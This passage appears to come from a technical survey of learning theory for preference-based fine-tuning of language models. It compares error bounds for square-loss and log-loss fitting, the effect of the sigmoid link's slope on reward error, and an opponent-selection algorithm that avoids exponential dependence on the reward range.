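The proof needs the label to have mean h*, but it does not need a correct probability for each value the label could take. This makes no difference for clean binary labels, because the mean of a binary variable determines its whole distribution, but it matters for other labels. Suppose three annotators judge each pair and y is the average of their votes, so that y can be −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1. Even if the annotators influence one another in ways that nobody has modelled, every step above still holds as long as the average vote has mean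 h*. A proof based on likelihood, such as the Hellinger argument for log loss, would need the right distribution over all four values. Labels rescaled by c(ε) to undo privacy noise are similar, since they keep the right mean but take values outside [−1, 1].

Even boundedness of the labels is more than the argument needs. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) assumes only sub-Gaussian noise, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. For noise ξ_i = y_i − h*(v_i) with variance scale one, and any α > 0, its argument gives

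α Σξ_i g_i − (α²/2) Σg_i² ≤ log(1/δ′), where g_i = h(v_i) − h*(v_i),

with probability at least 1 − δ′. Since ĥ minimises the square loss, Σg_i² ≤ 2Σξ_i g_i for ĥ. After a union bound over Π, setting α = 1/2 then gives Σg_i² ≤ 8 log(|Π|/δ). This is a shorter route to the same rate, but it bounds the error on the n pairs in the dataset rather than on new pairs from π_ref. Another concentration step is needed to get from one to the other.

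### Data collected in rounds

Some methods collect new comparisons during training. In the online algorithms of Weng and colleagues, each round draws one response from the current policy and one from π_ref. The distribution of pairs therefore depends on earlier labels, and the comparisons are neither independent nor identically distributed.

The proof survives with one change. In round t, let D_t be the expected excess loss given everything that happened before, minus the actual excess loss. Freedman's inequality was stated for such sequences from the start, and the bounds on the mean and second moment hold given the past. For the least-squares predictor after n rounds, the result is

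Σ_t E[(ĥ(v_t) − h*(v_t))² | past] ≤ 46 log(|Π|/δ).

The expectation in round t holds ĥ fixed and averages over the pairs that could have come up in that round. Dividing the sum by n gives the average error over all the distributions that produced the data. A bound on this average is weaker than a bound for the latest policy. If the predictor is badly wrong only on the kind of pair that appears in the last of 1,000 rounds, that round adds at most 4 to the sum, and so at most 0.004 to the average.

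Each round's label must still have mean h*(v_t) given the current pair and all earlier rounds. An annotator who tires over a session or tries to stay consistent with earlier answers would violate this condition.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of the bound that holds simultaneously at every round up to a limit T, with somewhat larger constants. A developer can then decide when to stop after looking at the results, and the guarantee still holds. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* also allows this, by taking a union bound over rounds as well as predictors, which adds log T to the bound.

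### When no policy in the class is exactly right

Suppose h* is not in the class, but some member g is within m of it on every pair. The total excess loss of ĥ may then be positive, because ĥ minimises the loss only over the class, which does not contain h*. The loss of ĥ is still no larger than that of g.

Chen and colleagues handle this by using Freedman's inequality in both directions. With high probability, every h in the class has a total excess loss of at least nM(h)/2 minus a logarithmic term. The total excess loss of g is at most 2nM(g) plus another logarithmic term. Since ĥ does at least as well as g on the data, combining the two gives

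M(ĥ) ≤ 4M(g) + K log(|Π|/δ)/n ≤ 4m² + K log(|Π|/δ)/n,

where K is a constant. Weng and colleagues adapt this into the lemma behind their results for noisy labels. They allow labels of ±C, which multiplies the logarithmic term by C², and their bound on the summed error has an added term of order nm².

The misfit appears squared because the expected excess loss of g is exactly its mean squared error. A cruder proof would bound the difference between the losses of g and h* on each record, which can be as large as 4m, and so give a term proportional to m instead of m². For m = 0.05, these are 0.05 and 0.0025, before constants. Weng and colleagues get their improved bound for corrupted labels by treating corruption as this kind of misfit.

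The lemma assumes that g is close to h* on every pair, but the proof uses only M(g). When the records are drawn independently from π_ref, g therefore only needs to be close to h* on average, and it may be badly wrong on rare pairs.

The factor of 4 in front of M(g) is harder to remove. Suppose the class contains only two predictors, one that predicts 0.5 on every pair and one that predicts −0.5, while the truth is h* = 0.01. The first is slightly better, with a mean squared error of 0.240 against 0.260. Least squares picks the first if the labels sum to a positive number. With 10,000 records the sum has mean 100 and standard deviation 100, so least squares picks the wrong predictor about 16% of the time, which raises the mean squared error by 0.02. That increase is of order 1/√n, far above log(2)/n. The bound above still holds only because 4M(g) is so large here.

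Foster and Rakhlin point out that a different algorithm can match the best member of the class up to an error of order log|Π|/n, for both square loss and log loss, even without realizability. Such an algorithm may combine predictors instead of choosing one. In the example, the average of the two predictors is 0, which has an error of only 0.0001. This helps little in preference optimisation, because the developer needs a single policy to deploy, and an average of several policies' predictions need not be the prediction of any policy in Π.

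### Infinite classes

A union bound doesn't work directly over infinitely many predictors. The standard remedy is a cover, a finite set of predictors such that every member of the class is within distance γ of one of them on every input. The covering number N(γ) is the size of the smallest such set. One proves the bound for the cover, then accounts for the distance between each predictor and its nearest neighbour in the cover. Chen and colleagues' version replaces log|Π| with log N(γ) and adds a term of order nγ to the summed error. With γ = 1/n, the added term is a constant.

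Log-linear policies show how large the covering number is. Such a policy has π_θ(a | x) proportional to exp(θ·ψ(x, a)), where ψ(x, a) is a known list of d features and θ a vector of d weights. Under DPO's parameterisation, with π_ref in the same family at θ_ref, the implicit reward difference is

z = β(θ − θ_ref)·(ψ(x, a) − ψ(x, b)).

Assume that every feature vector has length at most 1 and that θ stays within a distance B of θ_ref. Moving θ by a distance s changes z by at most 2βs. Since h = 2σ(z) − 1 changes at most half as fast as z, it changes by at most βs. It is therefore enough to cover the ball of weights to within γ/β, which takes at most (1 + 2βB/γ)^d points. With γ = 1/n,

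log N ≤ d log(1 + 2βBn).

Up to a logarithmic factor, d replaces log|Π|. For d = 100, βB = 10 and a million records, log N/n ≈ 0.0017, which gives a root-mean-square error of about 0.04 with constants set to one. A class of a million policies gave about the same error with 10,000 records.

For richer classes, log N(γ) can grow like a power of 1/γ, and the rate is slower than 1/n. If log N(γ) grows like 1/γ, the two terms in the simple argument above balance at γ = 1/√n, giving a mean squared error of order 1/√n. *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2024) refers to a finer measure of complexity, the critical radius, which improves this rate to n^(−2/3).

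### Neural networks

A neural network stored on a computer belongs to a finite class, so the theorem applies to it in principle. GPT2-large, which Zhou and colleagues used in their experiment, has about 774 million parameters. With 16 bits per parameter, log|Π| is about 8.6 billion. With 10,000 comparisons, log(|Π|/δ)/n is then about 860,000, whereas M can never exceed 4. Reducing the error to 0.04 would take about five trillion comparisons, even with constants set to one.

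The bound therefore cannot show whether a particular trained network is accurate, since the true error may be far below it. Fine-tuning from π_ref for a few thousand steps probably reaches only a tiny part of the class. But the union bound requires a class fixed before anyone sees the data, so we cannot count only the policies that training visited. Training a small adapter with a million weights reduces log|Π| to about 11 million, which is still too large for most preference datasets.

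The size of log|Π| matters less for comparing the two losses, because the clean-data bound for log loss has the same term and switching losses does not change the number of policies the learner chooses between.

The finite-class bound can also give useful numbers when a developer chooses between a few finished models. Suppose there are 20 checkpoints and 10,000 comparisons not used in training, with pairs drawn from π_ref. The class then has 20 members, so log(20/0.05)/n is about 0.0006. None of the checkpoints is likely to equal h* exactly, so the misspecified version of the bound applies. It guarantees that the checkpoint with the lowest square loss has a mean squared error of at most four times that of the best checkpoint, plus a small multiple of 0.0006.

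## Proving the log-loss bound over the same class

Fitting by log loss is maximum-likelihood estimation, because the policy with the lowest log loss gives the observed labels the highest probability. On clean data, its error bound has the same order as the least-squares bound, log(|Π|/δ)/n, and the proof is shorter. The bound also controls a stronger distance than squared error. This makes log loss provably better in some bandit problems, but most of the gain disappears when annotators compare responses of similar quality.

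With labels of 0 and 1, write p(v) for a policy's predicted probability that y = 1 and q(v) for the true probability, where v is again the prompt and the two responses. Let P_π(y | v) be the probability that the policy gives to the label y, and P*(y | v) the true one. The squared Hellinger distance between the two predictions is

H²(p, q) = (√p − √q)² + (√(1 − p) − √(1 − q))².

Some texts define it as half of this.

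### The proof

A natural way to compare a policy with the truth is the likelihood ratio P_π/P*. But its mean under the true distribution is at most 1 for every policy, and exactly 1 whenever both labels are possible, so the mean cannot separate good policies from bad ones. The mean of its square root can. For one record, let S = √(P_π(y | v)/P*(y | v)). Then

E[S | v] = √(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)) = 1 − H²(p, q)/2.

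The second equality comes from multiplying out the squares in H². Let D(π) be the average of H² over prompts and over pairs of responses from π_ref. For n independent records,

E[S_1 S_2 ⋯ S_n] = (1 − D(π)/2)^n ≤ e^(−nD(π)/2).

Markov's inequality says that a non-negative random quantity exceeds 1/δ′ times its mean with probability at most δ′. Applying it to the product and taking logarithms gives, with probability at least 1 − δ′,

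½ Σ log(P_π/P*) ≤ −nD(π)/2 + log(1/δ′).

The sum on the left is the total log loss of the true predictor, L*, minus that of the policy, L(π). Rearranging,

nD(π) ≤ L(π) − L* + 2 log(1/δ′).

A union bound with δ′ = δ/|Π| makes this hold for every policy in the class at once. By realizability the true predictor belongs to the class, so the maximum-likelihood policy π̂ has L(π̂) ≤ L*, and

D(π̂) ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n.

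The toss-up example from the least-squares proof shows how loose this bound is. If q = 0.5 on every pair and a wrong policy predicts 0.55, then H² is about 0.0025. Over 10,000 records, the bound on the chance that the wrong policy has the lower loss is e^(−12.5), or about four in a million. The actual chance is about 0.3 in a million.

### Why an unbounded loss does no harm here

The proof above doesn't need a cap on the log loss, although people often expect log loss to have worse guarantees because the loss on a single record can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a policy predicts 10⁻⁶ on a pair where q = 0.5, and the label is 1. The log loss is 13.8, but S is only 0.0014. The proof has to rule out a bad policy getting a low total loss by luck, and a huge loss on one record raises that total. S is large only when the observed label had a small true probability, which happens rarely if the labels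 are drawn from the true distribution. The Freedman proof does need a cap on the excess loss of each record.

The same method works for square loss, with e^(−U) in place of S, where U is the excess square loss on a record. For the least-squares policy, the method gives E[(p − q)²] ≤ 2.6 log(|Π|/δ)/n. The constant for log loss is 2, because H² is never smaller than (p − q)², and the better constant from the Freedman proof becomes 4 when converted to errors in p. For a million policies, 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, these constants bound the root-mean-square error in p by 0.066, 0.058 and 0.082 respectively, and differences this small are due more to the proofs than to the losses.

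Boundedness does matter when the labels do not follow any predictor in the class. Weng and colleagues prove no result for log loss under Huber corruption, and they give its unboundedness as the reason. Boundedness also matters with clean labels if no policy in the class is exactly right. Suppose the best policy in the class, g, predicts 10⁻⁶ on every pair and the true probability is 0.01. Its squared error is 0.0001, but its expected excess log loss, which is the KL divergence from the truth to g, is 0.082. The bound on D(π̂) then gains a term (L(g) − L*)/n, whose expected value is 0.082. Clipping limits the size of this term. With Rmax = 1, no prediction falls below 0.12, and the KL divergence is at most 9.5 times the squared error.

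### Infinite classes and data collected in rounds

Covering an infinite class takes more care under log loss, because two predictions can be close in probability but far apart in loss. Predictions of 0.001 and 0.000001 differ by less than 0.001, but their losses on a record with label 1 are 6.9 and 13.8. Measuring closeness in the implicit reward difference z avoids this problem, since changing z by s changes the log loss by at most s. For a log-linear policy under DPO's parameterisation, z changes in proportion to the change in the weights, so the cover from the least-squares proof also works here and gives the same result.

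When the learner collects data in rounds, the expected value of S in each round depends on what came before. Dividing each S by its conditional mean gives ratios whose product is a martingale with mean 1. Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's to whole sequences, then shows that the probability of the product ever exceeding 1/δ′ is at most δ′. The bound therefore holds after every round, with no log T term. Weng and colleagues state the lemma in this form for any discrete set of outcomes. For example, an annotator could also answer "tie", as long as some member of the class gives the right probabilities for all three answers.

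### From Hellinger distance to squared error

Since p − q = (√p − √q)(√p + √q), and the same holds for 1 − p and 1 − q, the two distances are related exactly:

H²(p, q) = (p − q)² · [ 1/(√p + √q)² + 1/(√(1 − p) + √(1 − q))² ].

The two denominators add up to at most 4, so the bracket is at least 1 and H² ≥ (p − q)². The bound on D(π̂) therefore implies

E[(p − q)²] ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n,

so log loss matches the rate of square loss in the distance that square loss controls.

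When p is close to q, the bracket is approximately 1/(4q(1 − q)). This approximation equals 1 when q = 1/2 and grows as q approaches 0 or 1. In the table, every prediction is too high by 0.03, so the squared difference is always 0.0009.

| Truth q | Prediction p | Squared Hellinger distance | Ratio to squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.0009 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.0013 | 1.5 |
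| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.0037 | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.0102 | 11.4 |

Suppose the true probability is 0.01 on every pair. With the same million policies and 10,000 records, D(π̂) is at most 0.0034. If π̂ makes the same prediction on every pair, the bound on H² keeps that prediction at or below 0.025, whereas a bound of 0.0034 on squared error would allow up to 0.068.

This does not yet show that least squares would do worse. If q is 0.01 on every pair, the labels have little noise, which also helps least squares. In a class that contains every constant prediction, both losses pick the same one, the observed frequency of label 1. The losses can pick different policies only if the data mix pairs with different amounts of noise. Log loss in effect divides each squared error by the variance of the label, q(1 − q), whereas square loss weights every pair equally.

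### The same argument in recent RLHF theory

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of this proof for a class of preference functions instead of policies. Each function assigns a probability to every ordered pair of responses, and the only restriction is that the probabilities for the two orders sum to one. The preferences need not come from a reward function, so the result also covers cyclic preferences.

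They first bound the squared error on the pairs in the dataset, then use a Chernoff bound to extend it to new pairs. The first display of the proof leaves out the factor of ½ that turns the likelihood ratio into its square root. Without that factor, the ratio's mean is 1 and the argument gives no bound. Restoring it raises their bound on the summed error from log(N/δ) to 2 log(N/δ), where N is the size of the class, and the constant for new pairs from 4 to 6. The rate doesn't change, so their theorems still hold with larger constants. Averaging over pairs inside the expectation, as in the proof above, avoids the Chernoff bound and gives a constant of 2.

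Weng and colleagues apply the bound directly to policies, treating each π in Π as the conditional distribution P_π. At this stage they need only policy realizability.

In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) study online learning with penalties other than KL. In each round they fit Bradley-Terry rewards by maximum likelihood over a finite class that contains the true reward. They set the squared width of their confidence bounds to 4e log(NT/δ) for T rounds, the same value that *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* derives from squared probability error.

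*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyses a likelihood method without using the Hellinger distance. It assumes that preferences depend on a low-rank matrix acting on the features of the two responses. One of its algorithms estimates this matrix by maximum likelihood with a penalty that favours low rank. The paper then bounds the gap to equilibrium by the squared error in the estimated matrix. This step relies on the model's structure. The Hellinger proof doesn't need that structure, but it doesn't bound the error in individual parameters.

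### Where log loss is provably better

The clearest advantage of log loss is in contextual bandits, where a learner sees a context, picks one of A actions, and observes the cost of that action only. Foster and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient First-Order Contextual Bandits*, used regression with log loss to predict costs between 0 and 1. Their regret, the total cost minus that of the best policy, is of order

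√(A · L_best · log |F|) + A log |F|,

where F is the class of cost predictors and L_best is the total cost of the best policy. The comparable guarantee for square loss has the number of rounds T in place of L_best. With two actions, a million predictors and 10,000 rounds, the square-loss figure is about 530 before constants. If the best policy's total cost is 100, the log-loss figure is about 80.

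The Hellinger distance explains the improvement. Let p and q now be the predicted and true mean costs. Because (√p + √q)² is at most 2(p + q),

(p − q)² ≤ 2(p + q) · H²(p, q).

Taking square roots, averaging and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E|p − q| ≤ √(2 E[p + q] · E[H²]).

Because E[H²] is at most 2 log(|F|/δ)/n, the average error is of order √(E[q] log(|F|/δ)/n) + log(|F|/δ)/n. If the costs are close to zero, the error therefore shrinks almost like 1/n instead of 1/√n. A bound on squared error alone does not give this faster rate, because it allows the same error in p whatever the cost.

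Wang, Kallus and Sun extend the comparison to reinforcement learning and add a third loss, the likelihood of the full distribution of costs. In their results, square loss gives the ordinary 1/√n bound, cross-entropy on the mean gives a bound that improves when the best policy's cost is small, and the full likelihood gives one that improves when the variance of that cost is small. If the best policy always costs 0.5, for example, only the last bound improves, because the variance is zero but the cost is not small. For binary labels, the mean determines the whole distribution, so cross-entropy and full likelihood are the same loss, and log loss on preferences has the advantages of both.

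There is also a lower bound for least squares, with two actions and a class of only two predictors. The best policy's cost is at most of order 1/n, but with constant probability least squares picks a policy that is worse by order 1/√n. A better proof for least squares therefore could not close the gap with log loss.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose half the contexts are quiet and half are noisy, costs are 0 or 1, and the learner has 10,000 records that show the costs of both actions. It must choose between the true predictor and one wrong predictor:

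| Context and action | True mean cost | Wrong predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet, action 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Quiet, action 2 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Noisy, action 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy, action 2 | 0.5 | 0.51 |

The best policy always takes action 1 and never incurs a cost. The wrong predictor takes action 2 in quiet contexts. Its total excess square loss has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.71. Half the mean comes from the quiet contexts, and all the variation comes from the noisy ones. Least squares picks the wrong predictor about 8% of the time. This probability stays the same for larger n if the wrong predictor's errors and the cost of 0.005 shrink like 1/√n.

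Under log loss, each quiet record adds −log 0.99, or about 0.01, to the wrong predictor's excess loss. The 5,000 quiet records add about 50 in total, while the noisy contexts contribute a standard deviation of only 1.4, so minimising log loss practically never selects the wrong predictor. Under square loss on the same data, noise in the cost of a bad action outweighs nearly conclusive evidence about the good one.

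### How much carries over to preference labels

A small-loss bound improves when good actions have costs near zero, because observations of those costs then have almost no noise. A preference label, however, is close to a coin flip whether the two responses are both excellent or equally poor, so the reward of the best policy doesn't affect how noisy the comparisons are.

Low variance in the label, q(1 − q), can still tighten the bound, but the variance is small only when one response is much better than the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, Rmax limits how small it can be. The error in p that the Hellinger bound allows is roughly proportional to the square root of the average variance. If Rmax is 1, the variance always lies between 0.197 and 0.25, so the allowed error can be at most about 11% smaller than if every pair were a toss-up (q = 1/2). If Rmax is 5, the variance can fall to 0.0066.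 The allowed error would then be about a sixth as large if every pair had that variance, but only 28% smaller if half did and the rest were toss-ups. Both responses come from the same reference policy, so a typical dataset probably contains many close pairs.

The two-predictor example has a counterpart for preferences. Suppose half of 10,000 pairs are toss-ups, for which the wrong predictor gives a probability of 0.51. For the other half, the true probability is 0.01 and the wrong predictor gives 0.02. Least squares picks the wrong predictor about 8% of the time, and log loss about 0.1% of the time. But a preference probability of 0.01 requires a reward difference of 4.6. If Rmax is 1, the true probability can't be lower than about 0.27. If the second half of the pairs have that probability and the wrong predictor gives 0.28, either loss picks the wrong predictor between 14% and 15% of the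 time.

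## Turning probability error into reward error: the slope of the link function

The proofs for both losses end with a bound on the error in predicted probabilities. Since the goal is a policy with high reward, the next step inverts the sigmoid to convert this into a bound on the error in reward differences. This step introduces the factor e^(2Rmax) in the published guarantees. It loosens the bound less under log loss than under square loss, because a bound on Hellinger distance limits the reward error more tightly than a bound on squared error does. The difference is negligible at Rmax = 1 and large at Rmax = 5.

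### Where the exponential factor comes from

Write z* for the true reward difference on a pair and z for the policy's clipped prediction of it, so that q = σ(z*) and p = σ(z). Suppose the policy overestimates the probability by 0.01:

| True difference z* | True probability q | Slope σ′(z*) | Predicted difference z | Error in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 2.10 | 0.10 |
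| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 4.82 | 0.82 |
| 4.5 | 0.989 | 0.011 | 6.92 | 2.42 |

The same probability error corresponds to a reward error 60 times larger in the last row than in the first. Dividing 0.01 by the slope at z* gives roughly the right reward error in the first two rows but underestimates it in the last two, because the sigmoid flattens further between z* and z.

A bound that holds for every pair therefore has to use the smallest slope in the range. By the mean value theorem, σ(z) − σ(z*) equals σ′(c)(z − z*) for some c between the two. The slope σ′(c) = e^c/(1 + e^c)² is largest at zero and falls symmetrically on both sides, so on the interval from −R to R it is never below σ′(R). Since 1/σ′(R) = (1 + e^R)²/e^R,

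|z − z*| ≤ (e^R + 2 + e^(−R)) · |σ(z) − σ(z*)|.

Zhou and colleagues use this inequality with R = 2Rmax, the level at which they clip predictions. The factor is 9.5 for Rmax = 1 and about 22,000 for Rmax = 5. Squaring it gives the e^(4Rmax) in their bound on the average squared reward error, and taking the square root at the end leaves e^(2Rmax) in their bound on the gap between the policies.

### What clipping saves

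Without clipping, z could lie anywhere between −Vmax and Vmax, and the same argument would give a factor of about e^(Vmax). With Rmax = 1 and Vmax = 20, the factor would be about 490 million instead of 9.5. Zhou and colleagues give this as the main reason for clipping, which makes the exponent depend on Rmax instead of Vmax.

The mean value bound is pessimistic, though, because it allows both z and z* to sit where the sigmoid is flattest. The true difference z* never leaves the range from −Rmax to Rmax. Given that, the ratio of reward error to probability error is largest when z* = Rmax and z = 2Rmax, so

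|z − z*| ≤ Rmax/(σ(2Rmax) − σ(Rmax)) · |p − q|.

The factor is now 6.7 for Rmax = 1 and about 750 for Rmax = 5. For large Rmax, it grows like Rmax·e^(Rmax) rather than e^(2Rmax). This inequality can replace the mean value bound in the proof of a guarantee for either loss without changing the other steps.

The sharper argument also changes the case for clipping, because it shows that the exponential dependence on Vmax comes from the mean value bound and not from the unclipped loss. Without clipping, the worst ratio is (Vmax − Rmax)/(σ(Vmax) − σ(Rmax)), which grows only linearly in Vmax. For Rmax = 1 and Vmax = 20, it is 71, about ten times the clipped value.

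### Paying for the slope once or twice

Near the truth, the expected log loss has curvature σ′(z*) and the expected square loss 2σ′(z*)², so an error of e in the reward difference raises them by about σ′(z*)e²/2 and σ′(z*)²e². If each excess loss is at most some small amount s, then

log loss: e² ≤ 2s/σ′(z*)

square loss: e² ≤ s/σ′(z*)².

The inverse slope appears once in the log-loss bound and twice in the square-loss bound. The extra factor matters at z* = 5, where it is about 150.

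This approximation holds only for small errors, but the Hellinger distance gives a version that holds for all of them. The point (√p, √(1 − p)) lies on a quarter of a circle with radius 1, and the Hellinger distance between two predictions is the straight-line distance between their points. If t is the angle of the point, then p = cos² t, and differentiating gives

|dt/dz| = ½√σ′(z).

Moving from z* to z within [−R, R] therefore changes the angle by at least ½√σ′(R)·|z − z*|. On a quarter circle, the straight line between two points is at least 2√2/π, or about 0.90, times as long as the arc. Combining the two and squaring gives

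(z − z*)² ≤ (π²/2)(e^R + 2 + e^(−R)) · H²(p, q),

where π²/2 is about 4.93. The squared-error route gives

(z − z*)² ≤ (e^R + 2 + e^(−R))² · (p − q)².

Both inequalities hold on every pair, so they also hold on average over pairs from π_ref, where the earlier proofs bound the right-hand sides. The comparison that follows is a calculation from these inequalities, not a published theorem. It takes a million policies, a million records and δ = 0.05, and sets the average squared Hellinger distance (for log loss) and the average squared error in h = 2p − 1 (for square loss) to log(|Π|/δ)/n, which amounts to setting the constants in those proofs to one. The entries are bounds on the root-mean-square error in the reward difference:

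| Range and inequality | Log loss | Square loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rmax = 1, smallest slope up to 2Rmax | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Rmax = 1, using that z* is within ±Rmax | 0.021 | 0.014 |
| Rmax = 5, smallest slope up to 2Rmax | 1.4 | 45 |
| Rmax = 5, using that z* is within ±Rmax | 0.27 | 1.5 |

The bound of 45 is vacuous because, with clipping at 10 and a true difference of at most 5, the error cannot exceed 15. Reducing the bound to 1 would take about two billion records under square loss, compared with 1.8 million under log loss. The sharper inequality lowers these requirements to about 2.4 million and 74,000, respectively, but log loss still needs far fewer records.

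At Rmax = 1 the two columns are close, and which is smaller depends on the constants. The constants from the earlier proofs multiply the log-loss figures by 1.4 and the square-loss figures by 3.2, which makes the log-loss bound slightly tighter at Rmax = 1 as well.

### Why published bounds look the same for both losses

Weng and colleagues list the same factor, e^(2Rmax), for log loss and square loss. Their lemma for log loss bounds the squared total variation distance, which for a binary label is (p − q)², and they suggest using the mean value theorem to get from there to rewards. The proof therefore loses the advantage of log loss before converting probabilities to rewards. On clean labels, carrying the Hellinger distance through to the reward error would replace e^(2Rmax) with e^(Rmax) in their bound, even without the sharper treatment of z*.

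A bound for linear rewards loses the same factor in another way. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, study reward models for several groups of annotators, and they take from earlier work by Zhu and colleagues a bound for maximum likelihood with a reward that is linear in d known features. Apart from a small regularisation term, it states that the average squared error in the reward difference, over the N pairs in the dataset, is of order

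(d + log(1/δ))/(γ²N), where γ = 1/(2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)).

Here L bounds the length of a feature vector and B the length of the weight vector. The quantity γ is the slope of the sigmoid at LB, and it enters squared although the loss is log loss. (The difference between two feature vectors can have length 2L, so the slope should strictly be taken at 2LB.)

The γ² in the denominator comes from dividing the random part of the gradient by the smallest curvature, γ, and treating the label noise as constant. But the variance of a label is q(1 − q), which equals σ′(z*). The noise is therefore smallest on the pairs where log loss has the least curvature, and a proof that takes this into account has only one factor of 1/γ. The bound of Mukherjee and colleagues is correct in form but does not show how badly maximum likelihood performs when rewards vary widely.

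### How much data square loss wastes

A larger upper bound for square loss might only reflect a weaker proof. To compare the estimators directly, suppose the reward difference on a pair is z = θx, where x is known and the true θ is 1. Half the pairs have x = 1 and half have x = 4. Annotators prefer the better response 73% of the time when x = 1 and 98% of the time when x = 4.

With s = σ′(θx) for the slope on each pair, the standard formulas for the variance of the estimate in large samples are

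log loss: 1/(n E[x²s])

square loss: E[x²s³]/(n (E[x²s²])²).

The variance of the estimate of θ is 4.17/n for log loss and 8.07/n for square loss, so square loss needs about 1.9 times as much data for the same accuracy. With 10,000 pairs, the standard errors are 0.020 for log loss and 0.028 for square loss.

Square loss estimates θ less accurately because it gives too little weight to the pairs at x = 4. The labels there are nearly always the same, but each pair carries more information about θ than a pair at x = 1 (0.28 against 0.20), because a change in θ moves z four times as far. Compared with log loss, square loss multiplies each pair's contribution to the gradient by 2s, where s is the slope of the link function. The slope is 0.018 at x = 4 and 0.197 at x = 1, so the pairs at x = 4 get about an eleventh of the weight they should have relative to those at x = 1.

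Square loss does only a little better than discarding the pairs at x = 4, which would raise the variance to 10.2/n. If nine in ten pairs are at x = 4, square loss needs 3.3 times as much data as log loss, up from 1.9 times.

Log loss is never worse in this comparison, because of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

(E[x²s²])² ≤ E[x²s] · E[x²s³].

Dividing both sides by (E[x²s²])² · E[x²s] shows that the log-loss variance is at most the square-loss variance. The two are equal only if s is the same on every pair that carries information about θ. When all pairs have the same x, both losses choose the θ that matches the observed frequency, so the estimates coincide. Square loss therefore has higher variance only when the data mix pairs with different slopes, and low curvature alone does not put it at a disadvantage.

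The same formulas limit the difference in any one-parameter model. If the slope s always lies between m and M, the ratio of the variances is at most (m + M)²/(4mM). For Rmax = 1, the slope lies between 0.197 and 0.25, and square loss needs at most 1.5% more data than log loss. For Rmax = 5, the slope can fall to 0.0066 and the ratio can reach 9.9. This happens, for example, when the parameter adds the same amount to every reward difference, about one pair in 1,400 is a toss-up, and every other pair has a true difference of 5. Square loss then gives each toss-up 38 times the weight of any other pair, so noise from these few pairs dominates the estimate.

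For large Rmax the worst ratio grows like e^(Rmax)/16, so part of the extra exponential factor in the square-loss bound is real, though its constant is small and the worst case needs an unusual mix of pairs. These results assume large samples, clean labels and a correct model, so they don't show which loss is better when some labels are wrong.

### Goals stated as a win rate

A developer who cares about win rates rather than reward can avoid inverting the sigmoid. If the goal is to win as often as possible against a fixed opponent, such as π_ref or another company's model, the quantity to bound is a difference between two preference probabilities, and both losses already control the error in those. The data must still cover the relevant responses, but the slope no longer enters either bound, and the advantage log loss had in the previous two subsections disappears.

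A guarantee on win rate is weaker than one on reward. Because the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, a policy within 0.1 of the best reward is within 0.025 of the best win rate against any opponent. But when the opponent is weak, a policy can be close to the best win rate without being close to the best reward. Against an opponent with reward 0, a response with reward 5 wins 99.3% of the time and one with reward 6 wins 99.8%. Both can therefore meet a guarantee on the win rate to within one percentage point, although the better one would beat the other in 73% of direct comparisons.

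Bounds for cyclic preferences have the same form, since there is no reward function to recover. Zhou and colleagues bound how far another policy in the class can beat a given policy. Their bound contains no exponential in Rmax, but it requires the data to cover more than a single comparator policy. They estimate the preference function by square loss, as χPO's version for cyclic preferences had already done on clean data.

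### Choosing better opponents

When the goal is high reward, a learner that can collect new comparisons has another way to avoid the exponential factor. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the factor to what the policy's responses are compared with. Several online methods draw one response from the current policy and the other from π_ref. As the policy improves, its response wins nearly every comparison, so the labels no longer show which of its responses are best.

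In the example with rewards 5 and 6, the two win rates against an opponent with reward 0 differ by only 0.4 percentage points. Against an opponent with reward 5, they are 50% and 73%. Detecting the difference against the weak opponent takes about 60 times as many labels, even after allowing for the lower noise in lopsided comparisons.

Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore replaces the opponent as training goes on. It divides training into ⌈Rmax⌉ intervals (Rmax rounded up), with T rounds in each. The opponent stays fixed within an interval and starts as π_ref. In each round:

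- The current policy and the opponent each write a response to the same prompt, and an annotator chooses between them.
- The learner refits the policy by log loss plus a bonus for a high predicted win rate against the opponent. The bonus makes the policy try responses that might turn out to be good.

At the end of an interval, a random choice among that interval's policies becomes the next opponent.

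The guarantee for one interval concerns the win rate against the current opponent. Summed over T rounds, the shortfall from the best policy's win rate is of order

√(dT log(T/d) log(|𝓡|/δ)) + βT·KL(π*‖π_ref),

where 𝓡 is a finite class of reward functions that contains the true one, d is the number of features in a linear model of preferences, and π* is the policy with the highest reward. Rmax does not appear. The theorem's value for the weight of the bonus is the reciprocal of what the proof needs, since the value as printed would leave a term of order T^(3/2). With the reciprocal, the bound follows.

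To return to rewards, the proof uses an inequality that holds whenever the opponent is not much worse than the policy. Let y be the policy's response, y′ the opponent's and y* the best possible one. If y is at most 1 better than y′ in reward, then

r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20Rmax · [P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

The condition on y means that it beats y′ at most 75% of the time. If y* beats y′ more than 80% of the time, the bracket is at least 0.05 and the right-hand side is at least Rmax, so the inequality holds because no reward gap exceeds Rmax. The inequality also holds for this reason if y beats y′ less than 45% of the time, because y* wins at least half of its comparisons. In every remaining case, both reward differences from y′ lie between −0.5 and 1.5, where the sigmoid is steep enough for the inequality to hold directly.

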